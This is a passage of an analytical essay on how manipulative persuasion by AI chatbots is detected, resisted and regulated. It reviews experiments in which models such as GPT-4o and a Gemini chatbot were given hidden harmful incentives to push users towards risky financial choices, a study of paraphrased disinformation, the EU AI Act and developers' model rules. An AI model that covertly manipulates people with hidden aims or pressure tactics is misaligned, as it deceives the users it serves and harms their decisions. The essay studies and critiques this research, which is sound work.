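In *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale*, Dash, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested whether rewording false claims makes them more persuasive. They had ChatGPT paraphrase false claims from two American campaigns, #StopTheSteal and #Plandemic. The paraphrases kept nearly the same meaning but used a vocabulary about 44% more varied. Some of the 1,200 participants saw verbatim copies, some saw paraphrases, and a control group saw other posts.

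Participants who saw verbatim copies were no more likely than those who saw paraphrases to think that the authors were trying to convince them, contrary to what the researchers expected.

Compared with the control group, people were significantly less willing to share verbatim copies, but not paraphrases. Only paraphrases significantly increased the impression that other people agreed with the campaign's broad claim. But copies and paraphrases did not differ significantly from each other on either measure, so the evidence that varying the wording helps messages avoid suspicion is weak. Neither version significantly increased belief in the false claims across the whole sample.

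Republicans, who already believed the claims more than Democrats did, were less likely to feel that anyone was trying to persuade them if they saw either kind of repetition than if they saw the control posts. (One caption in the paper has the direction reversed, but the coefficients are negative.) This exploratory result is worrying because it suggests that people may be worst at spotting a campaign whose message suits them. Leading detectors of AI-written text also failed to recognise the paraphrases.

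Repetition doesn't prove bad intent, since a health service may repeat the same advice about vaccines for years. Dash and colleagues didn't test an honest campaign, so we don't know whether readers would have treated one differently.

### Predicting who will change their mind

Shen and colleagues built a dataset called PUPPET from advice conversations between GPT-4o and 1,035 people in Britain and the United States. Each participant chose an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, and discussed it with the model for five to ten exchanges. Depending on the group, the model had no hidden incentive, a harmful one (such as promoting risky investments), or a prosocial one. Some versions of the model also tailored their advice to the participant's profile.

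Afterwards, participants rated the chatbot's intentions, how manipulative it was, and whether it had pushed them towards a harmful or a beneficial decision. Comparing these ratings between the harmful and prosocial groups would show directly whether participants saw the prosocial chatbot as more benevolent than the harmful one. The March 2026 version of the paper does not report that comparison and concentrates on whether software can tell the two apart better than people can.

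Existing detectors were poor at predicting how far people's beliefs moved. Shen and colleagues applied methods from earlier research on lying, mental manipulation and courtroom manipulation to the transcripts, and none of the resulting scores correlated above 0.04 with the size of the belief change. A simple rating of how persuasive the conversation was did a little better, at 0.14. This fits Google DeepMind's finding that counting manipulative cues poorly predicts their effect.

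The researchers then gave four language models each transcript and the person's starting belief, and asked them to predict the final belief. The correlation between predicted and actual change ranged from 0.38 to 0.46. GPT-4o did best, at 0.46, so its predictions accounted for about 21% of the variation in belief change. Adding details such as the person's age, income and personality substantially improved only one model's predictions.

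GPT-4o's predictions were only slightly more accurate than assuming that nobody's belief would change. Beliefs moved by 3.3 points out of 100 on average, with a standard deviation of about 22, so predicting no change would give a typical error of about 22 points (√(22² + 3.3²), the root mean square). GPT-4o's error was 20. The models could also partly predict the change from the starting belief alone, because someone who starts at 95 can rise by at most 5 points. A better test would measure how much the transcript improves predictions based on the starting belief.

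Even a perfect prediction of a message's effect would not identify manipulation, because good advice changes people's minds too. Shen and colleagues are right that detecting manipulative language and predicting its effect are separate tasks, and neither shows whether the adviser meant well.

### Discrimination and general suspicion

Since neither readers nor software does well unaided, researchers have tried warnings and training. These might help people tell manipulative messages from benevolent ones, or might just make them distrust all messages.

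Suppose Martin reads 200 chatbot messages, 100 manipulative and 100 benevolent, and rejects the ones he suspects are manipulative. Rejecting a manipulative message is a hit, and rejecting a benevolent one is a false alarm. The numbers are invented.

| | Hits (out of 100) | False alarms (out of 100) | Correct decisions (out of 200) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any training | 40 | 20 | 120 | 0.59 |
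| More suspicious of everything | 80 | 60 | 120 | 0.59 |
| Better at telling messages apart | 80 | 20 | 160 | 1.68 |

The last column is d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), a standard measure in psychology of how well someone can tell two kinds of things apart. It equals z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. For the suspicious Martin, that is 0.84 − 0.25 = 0.59, the same as before. He catches twice as many manipulative messages but makes the same number of mistakes overall, because he now rejects 40 more benevolent ones.

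If an experimenter showed Martin only manipulative messages, his hits would rise from 40 to 80 either way, so the experimenter could not tell which kind of improvement had happened.

General suspicion does more harm when manipulation is rare. If only 50 messages in 1,000 are manipulative, the suspicious Martin rejects 20 more of those than before, but also 380 more benevolent ones. He is better off only if falling for a manipulative message harms him more than 19 times as much as missing a benevolent one (380 / 20). That may well be true of messages that ask for his savings. For advice on smoking, suspicion does him more harm than good, because turning down version A, the honest advertisement for the programme, could shorten his life by years.

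### An interface that names the tactics

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, from October 2026, describes a chat window that points out manipulation as it happens. After the chatbot's third reply, a notice warns that the chatbot could be manipulative and names the kind of pressure it has just used. From then on, a small tag appears under any reply that uses emotional, cognitive or social pressure. Clicking on the reply highlights the manipulative phrase and shows an explanation of the tactic and the hidden incentive behind it. A summary styled like a nutrition label adds up the tactics used so far.

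The researchers tested the interface on 488 Americans who wanted advice from a chatbot. The chatbot ran on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and always had a harmful hidden aim, such as pushing people who asked about managing money into risky decisions. People's beliefs moved 15.3 points out of 100 towards that aim without the interface and 3.3 points with it, a 78% reduction. That is a bigger reduction than Rauchfleisch and Jungherr got by disclosing a campaign chatbot's intent, although the two experiments differ too much for a direct comparison.

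People without the interface rated a chatbot designed to mislead them 5.02 out of 7 for good intentions. With the interface, the rating fell to 3.51. Ratings of how ethical and reliable the chatbot was also fell a lot, while ratings of its capability fell less, so people seem to have lost trust in its motives more than in its competence.

People rarely challenged the chatbot's motives. They did so in 4.6% of their messages, argued with what it had said in 28.4%, and put up no resistance in 40.5%. People who resisted less moved further towards the chatbot's aim (r = 0.28), but they may have been easier to persuade from the start.

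Everyone in the experiment talked to a harmful chatbot, so no one could wrongly suspect an honest one. An honest adviser might also have scored 3.51 if the same notice had appeared beside its replies. The interface could in principle help people tell the two apart, because it tags specific replies and, if the tags were accurate, would leave an honest adviser's replies untagged.

In the experiment, the interface could tag the chatbot's messages because the chatbot wrote a plan before each reply, choosing its tactic and incentive. A real manipulator would not supply such a plan, so tags would have to come from the text alone. When two of the researchers tried to identify tactics that way, they agreed only moderately (kappa of 0.35 to 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement). A language model's agreement with them was close to chance, at 0.01 to 0.11. With tags that unreliable, honest and manipulative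 advisers would get similar warnings, and users could learn little except to distrust both.

Distrust may have spread beyond this one chatbot. After the researchers had told everyone its aim, trust in AI assistants in general had fallen in both groups. The belief that such assistants have their users' best interests in mind fell further among people who had used the interface. Repeating the test with an honest chatbot for half of the participants would show how much of the protection comes from better judgement.

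### Playing the part of a language model

Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) included both legitimate and malicious persuaders in their study, *Train Yourself as an LLM*. Some of the 274 American participants took a tutorial of about 15 minutes in which they played a language model in training. They predicted the next word, imitated example answers and picked the answer that would earn the higher reward, while learning how a model can use emotional appeals and personalisation. The other participants watched a video about the history of AI.

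Each participant then interacted with one of three chatbots. One asked for donations to Save the Children, another tried to get money by any means for no particular cause, and the third was a hotel-booking assistant that promoted certain hotels. The researchers told participants that no real money would change hands but asked them to act as if it would.

| | After the video | After the tutorial | Change (percentage points) |
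|---|---|---|---|
| Gave to Save the Children | 75.9% | 69.2% | −6.7 |
| Paid the chatbot that had no cause | 32.4% | 26.2% | −6.2 |
| Chose a promoted hotel | 60.0% | 44.7% | −15.3 |

Across all three, the tutorial reduced the odds of being persuaded by 42% (p = 0.045). None of the separate changes was statistically significant.

Even without the tutorial, people were more than twice as likely to pay the charity's chatbot as the malicious one, which had no cause, so they can tell a good request from a bad one when the difference is this obvious. People refused the malicious chatbot more often after the tutorial than after the video (73.8% vs. 67.6%), but they also refused the charity's more often (30.8% vs. 24.1%). The gap therefore didn't widen; it was 43.5 points after the video and 43.0 after the tutorial. If we count refusing the malicious chatbot as a hit and refusing the charity's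 as a false alarm, d′, which measures how well people told the two apart, was 1.16 after the video and 1.14 after the tutorial. This is consistent with general suspicion, and Fan and colleagues say that the tutorial seems to build a resistance that does not distinguish manipulative from legitimate intent.

This calculation is rough because only 76 people met the malicious chatbot, so a real improvement could have gone undetected, and because some people refuse to donate when they can't afford to. The amounts people paid suggest that the tutorial helped. Those who gave to the charity paid an average of $72 after the tutorial and $63 after the video, while those who paid the malicious chatbot gave an average of $43 after the tutorial and $61 after the video. But this evidence is weak, since only 11 people in each group paid the malicious chatbot.

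In the hotel scenario, people who had taken the tutorial rated the assistant as more truthful and socially responsible. Fan and colleagues see this as another hopeful sign, but neither rating measures whether people could recognise an honest assistant. For truthfulness, participants reported whether they had enough information to decide, and for social responsibility, they reported their attitude to AI persuasion in general.

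The hotel assistant's honesty is also debatable. Fan and colleagues class it as ethical, but it put "Featured" hotels first and often relied on slanted information and claims of scarcity. If that was manipulation, the largest drop in the table was a success for the tutorial; otherwise, the tutorial put people off a useful service. Version B of Martin's message, with its hidden commission, raises the same problem. Rejecting it counts as a hit if manipulation is defined by concealment, but as a false alarm if it is defined by whether the reader gains.

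## Tests that regulators, developers and researchers apply

Regulators, unlike researchers, can't leave the definition of manipulation open. A company that wants to put version B online needs to know beforehand whether it may hide the commission, and a developer has to decide what to train its model to refuse. Most of the tests they use combine several of the four views.

### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

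The AI Act is the European Union's main law on AI, and Article 5 lists the practices it bans outright. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* break the clause on manipulation into four conditions, all of which must hold:

1. Someone puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
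3. These techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise would not have.
4. The result causes somebody significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

Akbulut and colleagues say this defines manipulation mainly by its outcome. That seems only half right, because the second and third conditions concern the means. A chatbot that gave honest advice would not violate the clause, even if the advice led to serious harm.

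The Commission counts manipulation that nobody intended, whether the system learned the techniques from its training data or because they earned it better ratings from people during training. It makes an exception for incidental manipulation if the developer took suitable precautions. The clause can also cover influence that people notice but cannot resist, including some of the open pressure that Susser and colleagues leave out.

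The threshold of significant harm greatly narrows the ban. The harm can be physical, psychological or financial. Authorities should consider how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Bruises or temporary discomfort are normally too minor to count. The Commission also wants authorities to read the bans narrowly because violations carry the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

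One of the Commission's examples is close to version C, in which a charity uses guilt to get Martin to stop smoking. In the Commission's example, a therapeutic chatbot uses subliminal techniques to get people to quit, causing them some stress and discomfort. The Commission considers significant harm unlikely because the discomfort is temporary and the health benefit outweighs it. A system can therefore manipulate people for their own good without breaking Article 5, and the discomfort it causes them counts for little. The Commission adds that the chatbot makes no hidden attempt to influence people beyond promoting healthy habits, which is odd because subliminal techniques are themselves hidden.

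Version D, the cigarette seller's reassurance, is a more plausible target. On the invented numbers, it cuts a smoker's chance of stopping this year from 5% to 1%, so an authority could hardly prove that it kept Martin from quitting. But the harm only has to be reasonably likely, and its scale counts. If 100,000 smokers read the message, about 4,000 more of them would still be smoking at the end of the year (0.04 × 100,000).

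Version B would probably pass, because Martin gains from the programme. The hidden commission might still breach consumer law. The EU's rules on unfair commercial practices cover misleading omissions that are likely to affect what people buy, even if those omissions cause no significant harm.

### What the Commission means by lawful persuasion

The Commission contrasts manipulation with "lawful persuasion", which Article 5 does not prohibit. A lawful persuader may appeal to emotions as well as reason, but explains what the system is for, gives relevant and accurate information, and leaves people free to choose. The Commission also says that persuasion aligns the interests of both parties, whereas manipulation often benefits the manipulator and harms the other person. Consent can matter too. For example, a language-learning app may use subliminal techniques if its users know about them and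 freely agree.

This description draws on means, concealment and benefit, but gives no rule for when they conflict. Version B is accurate and beneficial but hides its purpose. An authority applying Article 5 would not have to decide whether to call it manipulation, because the case fails without significant harm.

The same threshold allows covert political persuasion. It would be hard to show that the covert chatbot in Velez and colleagues' eight-week experiment significantly harmed any of its users. Akbulut and colleagues counted smaller harms in their evaluation partly because low-level harm to individuals may add up to large-scale harm to society.

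According to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, the original bans have applied since 2 February 2025. According to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, two more took effect on 2 December 2026, but they concern AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice makes the final decision on what the clause means.

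### Article 50 and the duty to identify a machine

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 has required developers to design chatbots so that people learn they are dealing with AI. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) say that one prominent notice before the first exchange is usually enough, but chatbots that give health or financial advice will probably need to repeat it. Calling the chatbot an "assistant" is too vague, and a line in the terms and conditions does not count on its own. Developers can leave out the notice if the chatbot is obviously a machine, but the Commission limits this exception to cases where almost no doubt remains. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of global turnover, according to Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update*.

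The duty to disclose AI use rests on the view that concealment makes persuasion manipulative, but a chatbot can disclose that it is an AI and still hide its aim and who profits. This is a serious gap because Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that disclosing the intent to persuade weakened persuasion, while the AI label alone did not. They point out that their result doesn't cover AI-generated posts in a social media feed, where people may not already know that a machine is involved.

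The Commission says that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks such as booking or negotiating, must also disclose on whose behalf they are acting. An agent that wrote to Martin to sell him the programme would have to name the company that sent it, but apparently would not have to disclose the sales commission. A chatbot that only answered his questions would not have to name anyone.

Article 50 also has gaps when a person passes on AI-generated text. If a campaign volunteer pastes a chatbot's arguments into her own posts, her readers are not dealing directly with an AI. A separate rule requires labels on AI-generated text that informs the public about matters of public interest, but it doesn't bind people acting in a purely personal capacity, and it exempts text that someone has properly reviewed and takes editorial responsibility for. The Act also exempts systems built and used solely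 for scientific research, so an experiment like the one on Reddit might not need a label, although research ethics rules would still apply.

The Commission approved the text of these guidelines on 20 July 2026, less than two weeks before the duty began, and had published translations by November. A clearly labelled chatbot that follows Article 50 can still break other rules, such as Article 5.

### Political advertising

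Regulation 2024/900 comes closer to disclosing intent. It has applied in full since 10 October 2025 and covers political advertising in any medium, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke (2025). Every political advertisement must carry a label, and the website PULSE-Z lists what people must be able to find out:

- who paid for it and how much
- its purpose
- whether it relates to a particular election or piece of legislation

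Advertisers may use personal data to target people online only if those people supplied it themselves and explicitly agreed to its use for political advertising. They may not profile people by sensitive characteristics such as religion or ethnic origin, or target anyone at least a year below voting age.

This is also a test of concealment, but it covers the aim and the beneficiary, which Article 50 mostly leaves out. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr consider it a better model for persuasive AI but note that it does not govern chatbots. The test would not cover a chatbot whose developer had trained it to favour one party, because nobody would have bought an advertisement.

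The regulation may even push campaigns towards chatbots. Liberties' *Hungary's Online Political Advertising Market in Transition* (2026), a study of Hungary's parliamentary election in April, notes that major platforms suspended political advertising in the EU in response to the new rules. The European Partnership for Democracy warned that campaigning would move to influencers, bots and other tactics that are harder to monitor. This prediction is reasonable because campaigns still want to reach voters. In October 2026 the Commission launched a pilot version of a European repository for online political advertising, according to its page *Transparency and targeting of political advertising*. Private conversations with a chatbot would not appear in it unless somebody classed them as advertisements.

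### What developers tell their models

Developers can influence conversations that regulators never see. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, tells Claude not to influence people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or bypassing their reasoning. Claude may appeal to emotion or self-interest only where the appeal is accurate and relevant. This follows the view that judges influence by its means, and it allows an appeal to a smoker's well-founded fear. As a check for concealment, the constitution adds that if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, something has probably gone wrong.

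That check would miss a model that did not represent its behaviour as something to hide. GPT-4 may not have represented its salesmanship towards the consultants as manipulation.

OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, gives more weight to purpose. It forbids the assistant from steering users in pursuit of its own agenda, and it counts psychological manipulation, hiding relevant facts and one-sided emphasis as forms of steering. Version B doesn't fit this rule neatly, because the agenda belongs to the deployer. OpenAI would have to rely on its honesty rules to address the message's failure to mention the commission.

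Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is a policy for managing severe risks. Since September 2025 it has included a threshold for models that could cause severe, large-scale harm by substantially and systematically changing people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. This is mainly a test of outcomes, so a model could mislead one smoker after another about who earns a commission and still stay far below the threshold. A model that used only honest arguments might cross it if it were extraordinarily persuasive and people used it for a harmful cause.

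Akbulut and colleagues, also at DeepMind, evaluate process harm too, partly because a developer can observe a model's behaviour before release but not yet its effects on the public.

All three companies write their own rules and largely judge for themselves whether their models follow them. Outsiders can still use the rules to compare a model's behaviour with what its developer promised.

### Comparing AI with a deliberating public

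*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) tests whether AI has similar effects to a kind of influence that many people consider legitimate, whereas laws and developers' rules are used to check for something wrong with an influence. The paper uses deliberative polls for this comparison, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. In such a poll, a random sample of citizens state their opinions, read balanced material, discuss it in small groups, question experts who disagree with each other, and then state their opinions again.

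Hewitt and colleagues took 65 policy proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023. The proposals covered 12 topics, half of them about how chatbots should behave and the rest about taxes, benefits, voting and energy. In a new experiment, 4,088 Americans each used a scale from 0 to 10 to rate the proposals on one topic, talked to one of six AI models and then rated the proposals again. Three-quarters discussed their topic with the model, and the others talked about travel. Nobody told the models to persuade anyone.

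The measure compares the average change in support for each proposal with the change in the original poll. A model does well if the proposals that gained support among the deliberating citizens also gain support after people talk to the model.

The changes tended to match on both the general political questions (p = 0.02) and the questions about AI (p = 0.01). There was no significant match among people who talked about travel, so the content of the conversations seems to have mattered. These p-values suggest that the association is unlikely to be due to chance, but they don't measure its strength. The six models had similar effects on opinion, even though participants found some of them much more accurate, compelling and enjoyable than others.

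The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican hardly moved after the conversations with AI (+0.03), whereas it had narrowed by 0.31 points in the earlier polls on American politics. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear, but did not test this.

Hewitt and colleagues call the benchmark procedural, because people can accept it without agreeing on which way opinion should move. In that respect it fits the view that persuasion should be judged by its means. But it measures the resulting changes in opinion. If citizens deliberating in a poll came to favour ranked-choice voting, a chatbot that won people over to it with invented statistics would score well. A correlation also ignores the size of the changes, so a chatbot that moved every opinion twice as far as deliberation did would score as well as one that matched it exactly.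 Hewitt and colleagues accept that similar changes can have different causes, and don't want developers to train models to do well on the benchmark.

A deliberating public can also be wrong. If the experts at a poll all underestimated what a policy would cost, a chatbot with better figures would move people in the opposite direction and score worse for it. Organisers' choice of experts and reading material is also never completely neutral. Polls go out of date too, which is why Hewitt and colleagues left out immigration. Their answer is to investigate large differences one at a time, and to be particularly suspicious of any that would profit the company behind the model.

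This is a sensible answer, but somebody still has to judge whether the public or the chatbot had the better reasons. The benchmark is most useful for finding political questions on which a model's influence looks odd. It can't be used to assess a single message, and no deliberative poll has covered whether Martin should join his programme.

### Asking people later

Some time after the conversation, a researcher could also tell Martin who was behind the message, who profited, what it left out and which claims were false, and then ask whether he endorsed its effect on him. The European Commission uses a similar idea when it describes manipulation as leading people to decisions they might not have made "if they were fully aware of the influences at play".

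This test uses Martin's own values, so it doesn't depend on what a majority thinks, and it can reveal a secret such as the commission in version B. But researchers should ask him both whether he endorses his decision and whether he endorses how the chatbot got him to make it. After version C, he might be glad that he stopped smoking and still be angry about the line about his daughter.

A persuasive message may change the person who later judges it. Someone whom a chatbot has talked into a conspiracy theory may dismiss the full explanation as part of the plot. Martin may defend the programme because he has paid £200 for it. Waiting longer to ask people doesn't necessarily help. In the experiments by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, most of the opinion change had faded within ten months, so little of it was left for people to endorse or reject. Some of the smokers whom version D harmed most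 would also die before they could be asked.

Researchers could reduce these problems by telling a second, randomly chosen group everything before they decide. Suppose 60 out of 100 smokers join a programme after the ordinary message and 50 of them later endorse their decision, but only 35 out of 100 join when they know everything from the start. At least some of the 50 then endorsed a choice they probably would not have made with full information. They may be rationalising or may have found out that the programme works. Asking what they learned after joining would help distinguish these explanations.

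DeliberationBench compares people with a public that had time to think, while the test of later endorsement compares them with their own better-informed selves. The second comparison seems better for personal decisions, but it is less helpful for politics, because supporters of a policy can all sincerely endorse the one-sided conversation that convinced them.

### An experiment that would separate the views

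Most existing experiments can't show which view matches people's judgements, because they vary only one factor or change several at once. Akbulut and colleagues, for instance, varied the means, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr varied disclosure. An experiment could vary means, disclosure and benefit independently, which would take eight groups with two levels of each factor.

Suppose each participant in a short game has £5 of real money to put into one of two savings accounts, Blue or Green. A chatbot recommends Blue to everyone.

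- **Means.** Half of the participants get an accurate comparison of the accounts, including Blue's charge for early withdrawal. The other half get guilt and false urgency.
- **Disclosure.** Half see a notice that the chatbot has instructions to promote Blue and that its owner earns a commission. The other half see nothing.
- **Benefit.** Half draw a card telling them to keep their money in until the end of the game, which makes Blue worth £2 more than Green. The others must withdraw early, which makes it worth £2 less. The chatbot doesn't know which card anyone has.

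In their simplest forms, the views disagree most clearly about three of the eight combinations:

| The chatbot's message | Judged by means | Judged by concealment | Judged by benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate comparison, commission disclosed, Blue is worse for the participant | Legitimate | Legitimate | Manipulative |
| Accurate comparison, commission hidden, Blue is better | Legitimate | Manipulative | Legitimate |
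| Guilt and urgency, commission disclosed, Blue is better | Manipulative | Legitimate | Legitimate |

The researchers would measure participants' discomfort straight after the conversation. At the end, they would explain everything, compensate participants for any losses and ask them whether the chatbot had manipulated them. They could ask again a month later. If discomfort still predicted people's verdicts after accounting for the means of persuasion, disclosure and benefit, that would be some support for judging a message by the dissonance it produces.

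Researchers could also use people's choices to test Gorin's idea that manipulation fails to track reasons, without asking anyone for an opinion. An accurate comparison should sell Blue mainly to people whose card suits it, whereas pressure might sell it about equally whether or not the card suits it.

With 1,600 participants, each factor would compare 800 people with 800 others. If about half of them called the chatbot manipulative, the standard error of the difference would be 2.5 percentage points (√(2 × 0.25 / 800)), and the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of seven points. An interaction, in which one factor changes the effect of another, would have to be about 14 points to be as easy to detect. A researcher who expected people to forgive a hidden commission when the advice was good would therefore want a larger sample.

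The experiment would show what people call manipulation, though a philosopher could argue that most of them are mistaken. It also varies benefit but not goodwill, because the chatbot's owner doesn't know whom Blue suits. To test goodwill, the researchers could let the owner see the cards and choose whether to recommend Blue, and tell participants at the end what the owner knew.
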